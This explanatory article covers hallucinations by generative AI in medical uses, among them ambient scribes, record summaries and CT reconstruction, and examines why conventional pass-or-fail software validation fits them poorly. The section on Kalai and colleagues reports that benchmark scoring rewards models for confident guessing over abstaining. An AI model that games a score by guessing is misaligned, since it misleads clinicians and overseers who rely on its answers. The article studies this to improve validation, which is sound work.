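# Hallucinations and pass-or-fail validation of generative AI in safety-critical uses

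## Hallucinations and how medical software is validated

Generative AI systems produce new text, images or sound from patterns in their training data. They sometimes produce false output that looks right, which is usually called a *hallucination*. Hospitals and clinics use these systems to draft clinical notes, summarise records, answer medical questions and reconstruct scans. Makers of medical software have traditionally shown that a product is safe through pass-or-fail validation, in which they test it against criteria fixed in advance and declare it fit or unfit for its intended use.

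In a telephone consultation about a rash, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. An ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, still wrote a physical examination section describing the rash. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports this error from a test that ran the same simulated consultations through three commercial scribes. Nothing in the note reveals the error. Clinical notes normally have an examination section, so a doctor who read this one a month later would assume that a colleague had seen the rash.

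### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through a single step of the process. The model takes all the text so far, including its instructions, any transcript and whatever it has already written, and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

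pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called temperature. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next token.

In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, these become probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. A "greedy" decoder always picks the highest-scoring token. A sampling decoder draws at random according to the probabilities, so it picks one of the other three in more than a third of draws. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 87%, and raising it to 2 lowers that probability to 45%.

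No step in this loop checks whether the finished sentence is true. Most clinical text continues with findings after a heading such as "On examination", so findings get high scores. A call without an examination is an exception that the model has to detect from the transcript. This explanation is a conjecture about this scribe, but it fits the mechanism.

Sampling is also the simplest reason why the same input can give different outputs. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

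Developers can reduce this variation. If they fix the random numbers, a sampled run repeats itself as long as the model, the text and the computing conditions stay the same. If they set the temperature to zero, the decoder always takes the top token. Even then the output may change, which *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the last digits of a score depend on the order of the additions, which depends partly on which requests the server is processing together. When two tokens are nearly tied, those digits determine which one is chosen, and the chosen token affects every later step. Even a perfectly repeatable model can return the same false sentence every time.

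### Why a likely continuation need not be true

Some falsehoods come from errors and outdated information in the training text. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model trained on perfectly accurate text will still produce falsehoods of a predictable kind. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn. The capitals of countries follow no pattern, but they appear so often in the training text that models rarely get them wrong. A private person's birthday follows no pattern and seldom appears in the text. In the simplified setting they analysed, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should give false dates for at least about 20% of birthdays.

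The proof treats generation as a sorting problem. Take a set of plausible statements, of which |V| are valid and |E| are errors. Mix valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, half and half with errors drawn at random. Now sort the mixture by the model's own probabilities, and call a statement valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|. Each sorting mistake has a price. An error that lands above the line is one that the model will produce with at least that probability. Valid statements that land below the line matter for a less obvious reason. A model whose probabilities match the training text overall must place as much probability below the line as the text does, and the valid statements down there can absorb only a little of it, so the remainder falls on errors. Adding up the two kinds of mistake gives

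error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. With birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is small, and nobody can sort birthdays they have never seen. The error rate must therefore be high.

This result covers only the first stage of training, and later stages reduce hallucinations substantially. Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain to how models are scored. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because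 it often declined to answer.

The birthday argument applies almost directly to a system that answers medical questions from memory, since many medical facts appear in few texts. The argument explains less about the rash, because the relevant fact, that no examination took place, was in the consultation itself. Kalai and colleagues' framework allows for such errors, but under a different cause, a model that represents the task poorly. Their example is counting the letters in a word.

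Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations can be eliminated. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cites a theoretical argument by Xu and colleagues that complete elimination is not feasible for real-world language models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the Kalai team's work, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a system that abstains whenever it is unsure can avoid most falsehoods but leaves clinicians without answers they needed. In medicine, the missing answer can be an omission, meaning the output lacks information it should have contained, and omissions can also hurt patients.

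### What counts as a hallucination

Definitions of hallucination vary enough to cause practical trouble. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026), a scoping review of 21 sources, did not pool their numbers, partly because the sources defined the term differently. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer as a hallucination. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), includes nonsensical outputs in its definition.

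Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination more narrowly, as a plausible error, which is more useful for validation. Hallucinations can be impactful or benign, depending on their severity. The definition excludes errors that are obvious or that users can trace to a known fault of the device. Plausibility depends on the task and on who is judging the output. Granstedt and colleagues cite a 2013 Pew survey in which doctors disagreed with about a third of the diagnoses that patients had made for themselves online, though the patients had found those diagnoses convincing. Plausibility matters because a device with fewer harmful errors may still lead to worse outcomes if its errors are convincing enough to get past the people and procedures meant to catch them.

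An output can be wrong by two standards, because it may conflict with its source, such as a transcript or a patient record, or with the world. Kalai and colleagues call errors against the user's prompt *intrinsic* and errors against the training data or outside reality *extrinsic*. An output can fail one standard and meet the other. In one consultation about chest pain in Fox and colleagues' audit, the patient's answer to the allergy question is inaudible, but the scribe's note recorded an aspirin allergy. Even if such a patient had the allergy, the recording would not support the entry. Conversely, a patient may misremember a dose and the scribe may record it faithfully, so the note matches its source but is wrong about the patient. Defining a hallucination as an output that is false, or unsupported by its source, but plausible to the person using it covers both standards.

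### The main medical uses

An ambient scribe's output can be checked against a recording or transcript. A record summary condenses months or years of existing notes, so its source is longer and may contradict itself. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) points out that a hallucination can take a seemingly clerical tool beyond clerical work, since a product meant to summarise a conversation may add a diagnosis that nobody raised.

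Question-answering systems respond to clinicians or patients in ordinary language. Some rely on what the model learned in training, while others first retrieve passages from an approved collection and base the answer on those. MHRA describes a retrieval-based system, SmartGuideline, which draws on the clinical guidelines of England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, cites the documents it used, and withholds an answer when it finds nothing relevant.

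Some AI systems in imaging draft the radiologist's report, and others build the image itself. A scanner that uses less radiation or less time collects less data, and a neural network fills the gap with patterns learned from other people's scans. Computed tomography (CT) builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays. Granstedt and colleagues reduced the resolution of a CT image fourfold and had an AI model restore it. The restored image contained two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that did not exist. It looked like an ordinary scan, and the additions were evident only beside a reference image made from the full data. Older methods fail more visibly. For instance, when a scanner covers too narrow a range of angles, lines that a radiologist can recognise appear across the image.

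### How makers validate medical software

Conventional validation starts from the product's intended use, which is the general purpose that the people legally responsible for its labelling intend it to serve. Developers turn that purpose into requirements for what the software must do. They then write test cases, which pair an input with its expected result, and acceptance criteria, which define the test results required for the product to pass.

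Suppose a company builds a calculator that helps nurses work out a single dose of an imaginary drug. The requirements are 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, never more than 1,000 mg, and no answer at all for weights below 3 kg or above 150 kg. The company writes seven test cases:

| Weight entered | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 2.9 kg | refuses |
| 3 kg | 45 mg |
| 20 kg | 300 mg |
| 66 kg | 990 mg |
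| 67 kg | 1,000 mg (the cap) |
| 150 kg | 1,000 mg |
| 151 kg | refuses |

The acceptance criterion is that all seven results match the expected ones. Most of the cases are edge cases, where programmers tend to make mistakes. This follows the testing principles that RegDesk, a company that tracks device regulation, lists from FDA's guidance: the tester sets the expected result beforehand, a good test is likely to expose an error, and checking only the usual case is not enough. The records should also let someone else confirm whether each test passed.

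These seven tests are verification. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) defines verification as gathering objective evidence that the output of each development phase meets the requirements for that phase. Validation is the broader check that the finished product serves its users in its intended use. The calculator could pass verification and still fail validation if its requirements were incomplete. Suppose that in a trial on a ward, some nurses enter weight in pounds. A 20 kg child weighs 44 pounds, and for an entry of 44 the calculator returns 660 mg, which meets its requirements but is more than twice the right dose.

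Risk management addresses the harm such a mistake could cause. Under the international standard ISO 14971, manufacturers identify hazards (potential sources of harm), such as a wrong dose on the screen, and work out how each might reach a patient. For each hazard, they estimate the risk, which combines the severity of the harm with the probability that it occurs. Because this is the probability of harm, a wrong dose that a pharmacist always catches adds little to it. If the risk exceeds the manufacturer's own criteria, the manufacturer reduces it, preferably through design, for example by requiring users to enter the unit, and then assesses the remaining risk. Participants in MHRA's workshop thought ISO 14971 was a useful foundation for generative AI, but objected that current risk frameworks do not account for how well users can detect a hallucination.

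A second standard, IEC 62304, covers software from planning and requirements through coding, testing and release to maintenance. Its requirements are stricter for software whose failure could do more harm, and developers must control versions and follow up reported problems. If the company later lowers the cap to 900 mg, it creates a new version and must change the expected results and test again. Test results therefore apply only to the version tested. Under FDA's guidance on applications to market a device, as RegDesk summarises it, the test summary gives the software version tested and the overall pass or fail results.

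Manufacturers in Great Britain usually show that they comply with the Medical Device Regulations 2002 by following these two standards and ISO 13485, which covers quality management. FDA has built ISO 13485 into its quality rules. Those rules no longer use the term "design validation", but FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* explains that ISO 13485 still includes the elements of design validation.

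With the unit problem fixed and all seven tests passed, the company has fairly strong grounds to declare the calculator fit for use. Seven weights are a tiny sample of those that nurses will enter, but an engineer can read the code and see that a single multiplication handles every weight from 3 kg up to the cap. A correct dose at 20 kg is therefore good evidence that the dose at 21 kg will be correct too. The same version will also still give 300 mg for 20 kg next year. The tester can detect a wrong result, such as 310 mg, by comparing two numbers.

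## Assumptions of pass-or-fail testing that plausible errors break

The dose calculator's seven tests are convincing because six assumptions hold for calculators. The same weight gives the same dose every time. The inputs and outputs fall within a known range, and each weight has one correct dose. A fault that a programmer corrects stays corrected. A nurse or pharmacist has a fair chance of noticing a wrong dose, and the version on the ward is the one the company tested. Generative systems weaken all six assumptions, though some of the losses matter less than they seem to. A tester can usually replace a failed assumption with a weaker one.

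### Identical outputs

The most familiar obstacle to pass-or-fail testing is that output varies between runs. Suppose an ambient scribe invents a physical examination in one out of ten runs of the same telephone consultation. A tester who runs the recording once has a 90% chance of seeing a note without the error. Ten runs would expose it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so repeating runs deals with much of the problem. FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) records an advisory committee's recommendation that premarket evaluations of generative AI devices cover repeatability, reproducibility and hallucination rates.

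If the maker sets the scribe to produce the same note every time it processes a given recording, the scribe might invent an examination in every run of one recording out of ten, and never for the other nine. Doctors would receive as many false notes as before. Running a recording again would reveal nothing new, so the tester would need more recordings. Fixed outputs help engineers reproduce and investigate faults, but they do not make the notes more accurate.

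### Listing inputs and outputs

Nobody can read a language model's parameters the way an engineer reads a calculator's code, so one correct consultation note is weaker evidence that the next will be correct than one correct calculation would be. Granstedt and colleagues link hallucinations to instability, which means that a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. Language models' test scores can change greatly when testers reword the instructions. In imaging, researchers look for instability by making a small change to a scan and adjusting that change until the output differs as much as possible. This method can show that a network is unstable, but not whether the changed image would fool a radiologist.

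The possible outputs are no easier to list than the inputs. If a note has 20 places where the model could plausibly continue in either of two ways, one recording can lead to 2²⁰ (just over a million) different notes. *Regulatory Science Challenges for Generative AI Applications in Medical Devices* (Garcia and Badano, 2024) points out that open-ended inputs and outputs make even the scope of a product's intended use difficult to define.

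Makers can narrow the range, for example by building a system that answers only from approved guidelines. Testers can sample the remaining range by describing the kinds of case the product will be used for, dividing them into groups such as telephone and face-to-face consultations, and drawing test cases from each group. They can then estimate the error rate for similar cases, with an uncertainty that depends on how many cases they tested.

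The sampled cases must also be new to the model. Many medical products run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model usually trained by another company on text the product's maker cannot inspect. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, a commentary on medicines manufacturing, argues that the maker therefore cannot prove that the training text contained none of its test cases or near copies of them. A good score might then reflect memorization. The risk is higher with published test sets, and using recordings made after the model's training ended largely avoids it.

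### One correct answer

The calculator's tester can compare 310 with 300, but a scribe's tester has no single correct answer, because two good notes of the same consultation may have hardly a sentence in common. Granstedt and colleagues observe that most language tasks have several acceptable outputs, and that human evaluation remains the preferred way to develop a reference standard, which is what testers check outputs against. Human evaluation is expensive, and Garcia and Badano call it subjective and highly variable. Sometimes nobody knows the truth, because the patient dropped out of the study or the doctors disagreed about the diagnosis.

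For many uses, testers can check whether the source supports each statement instead of whether the whole output is correct. Garcia and Badano describe FDA research that takes a similar approach to radiology reports, checking whether the findings in a generated report also appear in a reference report. The reverse check, whether the reference findings appear in the generated report, would catch omissions. Both checks are easier than judging whether one report is as good as another, but any mistake in the reference report carries over into the result.

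Some imaging tasks have no unique answer. Positron emission tomography (PET) tracks a radioactive tracer through the body, while CT measures how tissue absorbs X-rays. The physics differs so much that a PET scan does not determine a single matching CT image. Granstedt and colleagues conclude that a model that generates CT from PET must be expected to hallucinate. They advise against using generative models for such problems, so a company can reject that use without running any tests.

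### Permanent fixes

The calculator's maker could correct the unit problem and rerun the tests to confirm the fix. An invented examination has no single faulty line of code behind it. Developers can train the model further, but Granstedt and colleagues describe an "alignment tax", in which a model improves in one area and gets worse in another. A scribe trained to stop inventing examinations, for example, might start leaving out real ones. Further training can also undo earlier improvements.

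Remedies outside the model have drawbacks too. In many retrieval systems, a language model writes the search request and can get it wrong. Outdated documents can also make the answers worse. Some filters estimate how likely each statement is to be true and delete the doubtful ones. To reach high confidence, they often delete a substantial part of the response, which can replace hallucinations with omissions. According to Granstedt and colleagues, none of the methods they reviewed prevents hallucinations.

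After a fix, a company can show that the error rate fell for the kind of case that failed and did not rise elsewhere. It has to repeat the whole test to show this, because rerunning only the failed cases would not reveal errors the fix introduced elsewhere.

### Whether hallucinations can be eliminated

Requiring zero hallucinations would be simpler, if a system could meet that requirement. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024) treats truth as a function that assigns one correct output to every prompt. A model hallucinates if it departs from that function on any prompt. The proof, in outline, is a diagonal argument. Let h₁, h₂, h₃, ... be the versions of a model that training could produce, and let s₁, s₂, s₃, ... be all possible prompts. Let the correct answer to each prompt sᵢ be some text other than the output of hᵢ. Then h₁ is wrong about s₁, h₂ is wrong about s₂, and every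 version is wrong about at least one prompt. If the list repeats each version endlessly, each one is wrong about infinitely many prompts.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) states as a corollary that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations through internal methods, such as reasoning step by step before it answers. The survey uses this to support external aids such as document retrieval and human intervention, but the theorem does not show that those aids are sufficient.

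The proof shows that every model gets some conceivable set of truths wrong, but it does not show that the facts of a telephone consultation belong to that set. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational capabilities, and that it offers little insight into probabilities. A model can fail on infinitely many prompts and still fail rarely, as *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues. For example, if the failing prompts turn up with probabilities of one in two million, one in four million, one in eight million and so on, the model fails on average once in a million prompts.

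Kalai and colleagues reply with the counterexample of a system that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never states a falsehood. Under the definition that Xu and colleagues use, this system still fails constantly, because "I don't know" is not the correct answer. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether abstaining counts as hallucinating.

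The counterexample shows that falsehoods are avoidable, but not that a broadly useful model can avoid them all. The lower bound on errors from the birthday argument includes a term, δ, that measures how far a model departs from its training text. A model that never errs must have a large δ wherever the bound would otherwise force errors. The first stage of training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling the probabilities of the statements it rates as likely. Later training can increase δ.

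Kalai and colleagues propose to encourage abstention by stating a confidence target t in a test's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right is worth half a point on average, and one with an 80% chance loses a full point.

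Abstention works only if the model has a usable signal of its own uncertainty, and the evidence for such a signal is mixed. Drapeau objects that the probability of a token does not measure whether a statement is true, so a model can produce fluent, high-probability text that is entirely wrong. But Kalai and colleagues reproduce results in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, though less closely after reinforcement learning. They also cite studies that found signals inside models that predict accuracy. A company that relies on abstention should therefore test the signal on its own task. It should also count abstentions alongside falsehoods.

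### Errors that users notice

Testers often count errors before any user sees the output. That count fairly compares two products only if users catch a similar share of each product's errors. Granstedt and colleagues argue that this condition fails for AI, because its errors vary in plausibility as well as impact. Conventional devices also make serious errors, but clinicians learn to recognise them. For example, a radiologist who sees that the software has smoothed a lesion too much can switch the smoothing off.

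In their CT examples, they class both the lines caused by scanning from a narrow range of angles and the invented loops of bowel as impactful errors. A radiologist who sees the lines has reason to distrust the image, but nothing about the loops signals an error. Comparison with a reference image showed that the loops were invented, but that image would not normally be available in practice because these methods are meant to avoid collecting the full data.

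A small calculation with invented figures shows how the device with fewer errors can do more harm:

| | Conventional device | AI device |
|---|---|---|
| Impactful errors per 1,000 scans | 40 | 10 |
| Share that users catch | 95% | 60% |
| Impactful errors that users miss, per 1,000 scans | 2 | 4 |

The AI device makes a quarter as many impactful errors as the conventional device, but twice as many go unnoticed by users. Users miss 5% of the conventional device's errors, so the AI device becomes more dangerous once its users miss more than 20% of its errors. The AI device would still have scored better on a test that counted only errors in the output.

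Granstedt and colleagues use a mock diagram to illustrate how an error count can rank two devices in the wrong order, but they do not measure how often this happens. They do cite legal cases in which plausible AI errors got past professionals, and a clinical report of an AI reconstruction that added a false cartilage injury to an MRI scan. An error's impact can also change over time, since a false detail that is harmless today may affect treatment when another doctor reads the record next year.

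Even a careful reviewer can miss errors that no single output reveals. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved manufacturing procedures. Each rating looked reasonable, and staff approved them all. A periodic review later showed that the tool had rated every deviation from one packaging site as medium or low risk, although some should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it gave a report a low score when words such as "sterile" were missing.

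Testers can include users in a test by planting known errors in realistic outputs and counting how many the users find. This measures the catch rates assumed in the table above. Finding a pattern like the one at the packaging site requires a different check that compares a few months of outputs by site or patient group.

### The tested version and the version in use

The calculator changes only when its maker releases a new version, but a product built on someone else's foundation model can change without its maker doing anything. Drapeau points out that the vendor may change the model's parameters, built-in instructions or safety filters whenever it chooses. If the product's maker cannot see these changes, it cannot tell when its test results no longer apply.

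Contracts can solve part of this. A maker can insist on a fixed model version, advance notice of changes and enough time to test again. Ordinary version control then works much as it does for the calculator. Without those terms, the maker has to keep testing the product in use.

The setting matters as well as the software. The drug company with the deviation tool now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site its training data didn't cover. Hospitals face a similar question when they start using an AI scribe in an emergency department after it passed its tests in general practice.

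### A draft rule for medicines manufacturing

European regulators have tried to write several of these assumptions into a rule. *Annex 22* is a draft addition on artificial intelligence to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards that drug factories must follow. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of medicines inspectorates, consulted on its draft jointly with the European Commission from July to October 2025. The draft governs factories, not clinical notes or medical devices, but it addresses the same problem of validation.

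The draft concerns critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are both static (they do not learn during use) and deterministic (identical inputs give identical outputs). It concludes that companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. Companies may use them in other work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

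The draft sets out a demanding form of pass-or-fail validation for the models it allows. An expert in the process describes the expected inputs, including rare variations, and approves the acceptance criteria before testing begins. The test data must cover every relevant subgroup and stay separate from the training data. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's performance as it would in any other manual process.

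Determinism is a poor criterion for deciding which models to allow. A language model with fixed outputs could meet the definition of a deterministic model and still repeat the same falsehood in every batch record. The draft would still ban that model, even though its stated reason for banning language models would no longer apply. Drapeau makes a related point from inside the industry, where companies routinely validate processes that vary. Drapeau attributes the difficulty to the combination of random outputs with unknown training data, unreliable confidence signals, explanations that may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and changes that the vendor controls.

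The draft drew about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' group is drafting the text, began to reconsider. EMA (2026) noted that industry had asked for a more flexible approach that might allow generative AI in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. In May 2026, the group's chair, Brendan Cuddy, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters were to decide whether the text could move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models and instead consider a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and how companies can reduce the risks.

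EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. The event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions for experts. One is about high-risk areas where faults are hard to detect but have a high impact on patients, which is close to the combination that worries Granstedt and colleagues. Others are about how reliably guardrails can prevent or contain hallucinations, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits regardless of the safeguards.

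EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of giving the European Commission the final text of Annex 22 in the last quarter of 2026. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. Its exclusion of generative AI was therefore still a proposal, and the final wording may differ.

### Verdicts that rest on a rate

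Defenders of pass-or-fail validation can fairly object that much of this criticism applies to a crude version of it. Many established tests allow some failures and still give a clear result. Regulators judge a diagnostic test partly by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it detects, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. A maker can set minimum values for both in advance, and a test that meets them passes even though it misdiagnoses some patients. FDA's advisory committee expected the same measures for diagnostic devices that use generative AI.

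Factories use similar reasoning when they inspect a sample from a batch. Suppose an inspector draws 50 vials at random from a large batch and accepts the batch if no more than one is defective. If a share q of the vials is defective, the chance of acceptance is

(1 − q)⁵⁰ + 50q(1 − q)⁴⁹

The first term is the chance of finding no defective vials, and the second is the chance of finding exactly one. A batch with 1% defective vials passes about 91% of the time, and a batch with 10% passes about 3% of the time. The rule gives a yes-or-no decision with known chances of being wrong, which the factory can reduce by inspecting more vials. Passing does not prove that a batch is free of defects.

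A hospital could treat notes from a scribe in the same way, which would largely resolve the objections that outputs vary and inputs are endless. The draft Annex 22 already includes the main elements of this approach for the models it allows. It requires acceptance criteria based on measures such as sensitivity, and test sets large enough for adequate statistical confidence. It also requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. That requirement is hard to meet because, according to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process.

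Drapeau also proposes testing the user and the AI together. Factories that fill sterile vials run a simulation in which a growth medium replaces the drug and operators carry out all their normal tasks. The equipment and the operators pass or fail together. Drapeau would likewise qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task. The tests would check whether that person can spot a fabricated reference, or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. Any change to the person's role, the system, its version or the task would require a reassessment.

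Sampling vials works because inspectors have an agreed definition of a defect and can usually recognise one. Testers checking clinical notes have to establish both conditions themselves. If reviewers miss half of the false statements, the measured error rate will be about half the true one, and a larger sample will only make the wrong figure more precise. If reviewers disagree about which discrepancies count as errors, the same scribe can pass with one group and fail with another.

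## Deciding what counts as an error and how serious it is

A validation starts with a written definition of an error. Testers should agree on it before they see any outputs, because they may be tempted to change a later definition so that the product passes. The definition has to cover the task and its user, the reference standard, the unit of counting, and the types of error and their severity.

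### The task and its user

A false sentence that is harmless in one use can be dangerous in another. Participants in MHRA's workshop thought the risk depends on what kind of patient information the output contains and how widely it will spread, for example at a large meeting. Some sorted uses into three groups. They thought AI should never work without human oversight in the riskiest group, where an error could have severe consequences. They put clinical notes and summaries in the middle group, which would need close supervision, and administrative support, help with research and patient engagement in the low-risk group.

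Patient engagement doesn't fit well in the low-risk group. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) grades AI systems' answers to patients, and its example of catastrophic advice is "stop your insulin". A doctor who read that in a draft would probably question it, but a patient with diabetes might follow it. A validation plan should therefore name the user and list what that user might do in response to the output.

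### The reference standard

An AI scribe's output is easy to check against the recording or transcript, which settles most disputes. Answers to questions are harder to judge, because when no document settles the matter, a panel of experts has to, and experts disagree. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) cites a comparison of orthodontic chatbots in which the three orthodontists who set the benchmark agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

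To avoid this problem, Allaf and Ozcan built 45 of their 100 test questions around things that do not exist, such as an invented brand of dental bracket. Any detailed description of the bracket must be false, so nobody needs a panel to judge it. But clinicians rarely ask about things that do not exist, so the results measure how easily a false premise misleads a model, not how often it errs in ordinary use.

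Statements that are true but unsupported by the source can make up a large share of the hallucinations counted. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o gave 23 hallucinated answers to questions about British clinical guidance. Twelve contained information that was correct but did not match the source. A reviewer who checked only whether the statements were true would have passed some of those answers. Requiring answers to match the source makes sense for a product that is supposed to answer from approved guidance, because a statement from anywhere else has not gone through the same approval.

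Some statements will be impossible to check, and these should have their own category. Allaf and Ozcan looked up citations in two databases, and some lookups failed for technical reasons. Under the usual convention, which treats every unverified citation as a hallucination, 89.8% of answers contained at least one hallucination. When they counted only citations whose lookups worked but found no match, the figure fell to 74.2%. The difference came from 78 answers that had been counted only because of failed lookups.

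### The unit of counting

The largest sentence-by-sentence review of AI-written notes shows how much error rates depend on the unit used to count errors. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly mock primary care ones. An early version of GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the 450 notes, under varying instructions. The team recruited and trained 50 doctors, and paid them £5 per note. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of a note, and whether the note had kept each clinically relevant sentence of the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

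| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The last two rows are the counts divided by 450. There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. The omission percentage is only a little more than twice the hallucination percentage because omissions are counted per transcript sentence and hallucinations per note sentence, and a transcript has almost four times as many sentences as a note. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, but a note had on average more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The 3.45% also understates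 how often notes leave out relevant material, because the transcript sentences include greetings and small talk that no note should keep.

The 1.47% is an average across good and bad instructions, a deliberately bad note format and one batch of notes written by clinicians, so it is not the error rate of any one product. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company that sells an ambient scribe, and its senior clinicians had the final say on the labels. The labels may still be right, but a buyer would want outsiders to repeat the exercise. The best instructions were also adjusted repeatedly, largely on the same small set of consultations, so they might do less well on new ones.

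A rate per sentence helps developers find where errors occur, but a doctor signs a whole note. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination, and each sentence is independent of the others, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. For major hallucinations alone, which affected 0.65% of sentences, the same calculation gives about 18%.

Errors are rarely independent, however. A scribe that mistakes a relative's illness for the patient's may repeat the mistake in the history, the assessment and the plan. A 30-sentence note has 30 × 0.0147 = 0.44 hallucinations on average, however they are distributed, so

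share of notes with a hallucination = 0.44 / (average number in an affected note)

If every affected note had exactly one error, 44% of notes would be affected. If errors occurred independently, affected notes would average about 1.2 errors each, and 36% of notes would be affected. If errors came in clusters of three, only 15% of notes would be affected, but each would be much worse.

Asgari and colleagues' data contain at least one strong cluster of hallucinations, from an experiment in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. The 25 notes in that experiment contained 54 hallucinations, compared with 9 in an experiment that used a structured instruction without this step. Even if the other 137 hallucinations were each in a different note, at most 162 of the 450 notes (36%) contained one, and the true share is probably lower. Fox and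 colleagues found milder clustering in commercial scribes. About 265 distinct errors affected 31% of the scribes' notes, compared with the roughly 37% expected if the errors had been scattered at random.

Each unit can also give a misleading rate. Adding ten harmless true sentences to every 30-sentence note would lower the hallucination rate from 1.47% to 1.10% of sentences without removing a single error. Counting claims works better for long sentences that contain several facts, but testers then need a rule for splitting sentences into claims. A rate per note counts a note with one wrong date the same as a note with five major errors, and it penalises long notes. For scribes, the most useful headline figure is probably the share of notes with at least one major error, reported alongside the number of errors per affected note.

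### Types of error

Asgari and colleagues divide hallucinations into four types and treat omissions separately. The examples below come from their annotated notes.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The note contains something nobody mentioned | An urgent referral to the emergency department | 82 |
| Negation | The note denies something that was said | "No other significant symptoms", although the patient felt tired and hot | 56 |
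| Wrong context | The note mixes up separate facts | Mould in the patient's home becomes mould at work | 33 |
| Wrong cause | The note links facts that nobody linked | Chest pain becomes "possibly stress related" | 20 |
| Omission | The note leaves out relevant information | Advice to call back at once if a pregnancy test is positive | 1,712 |

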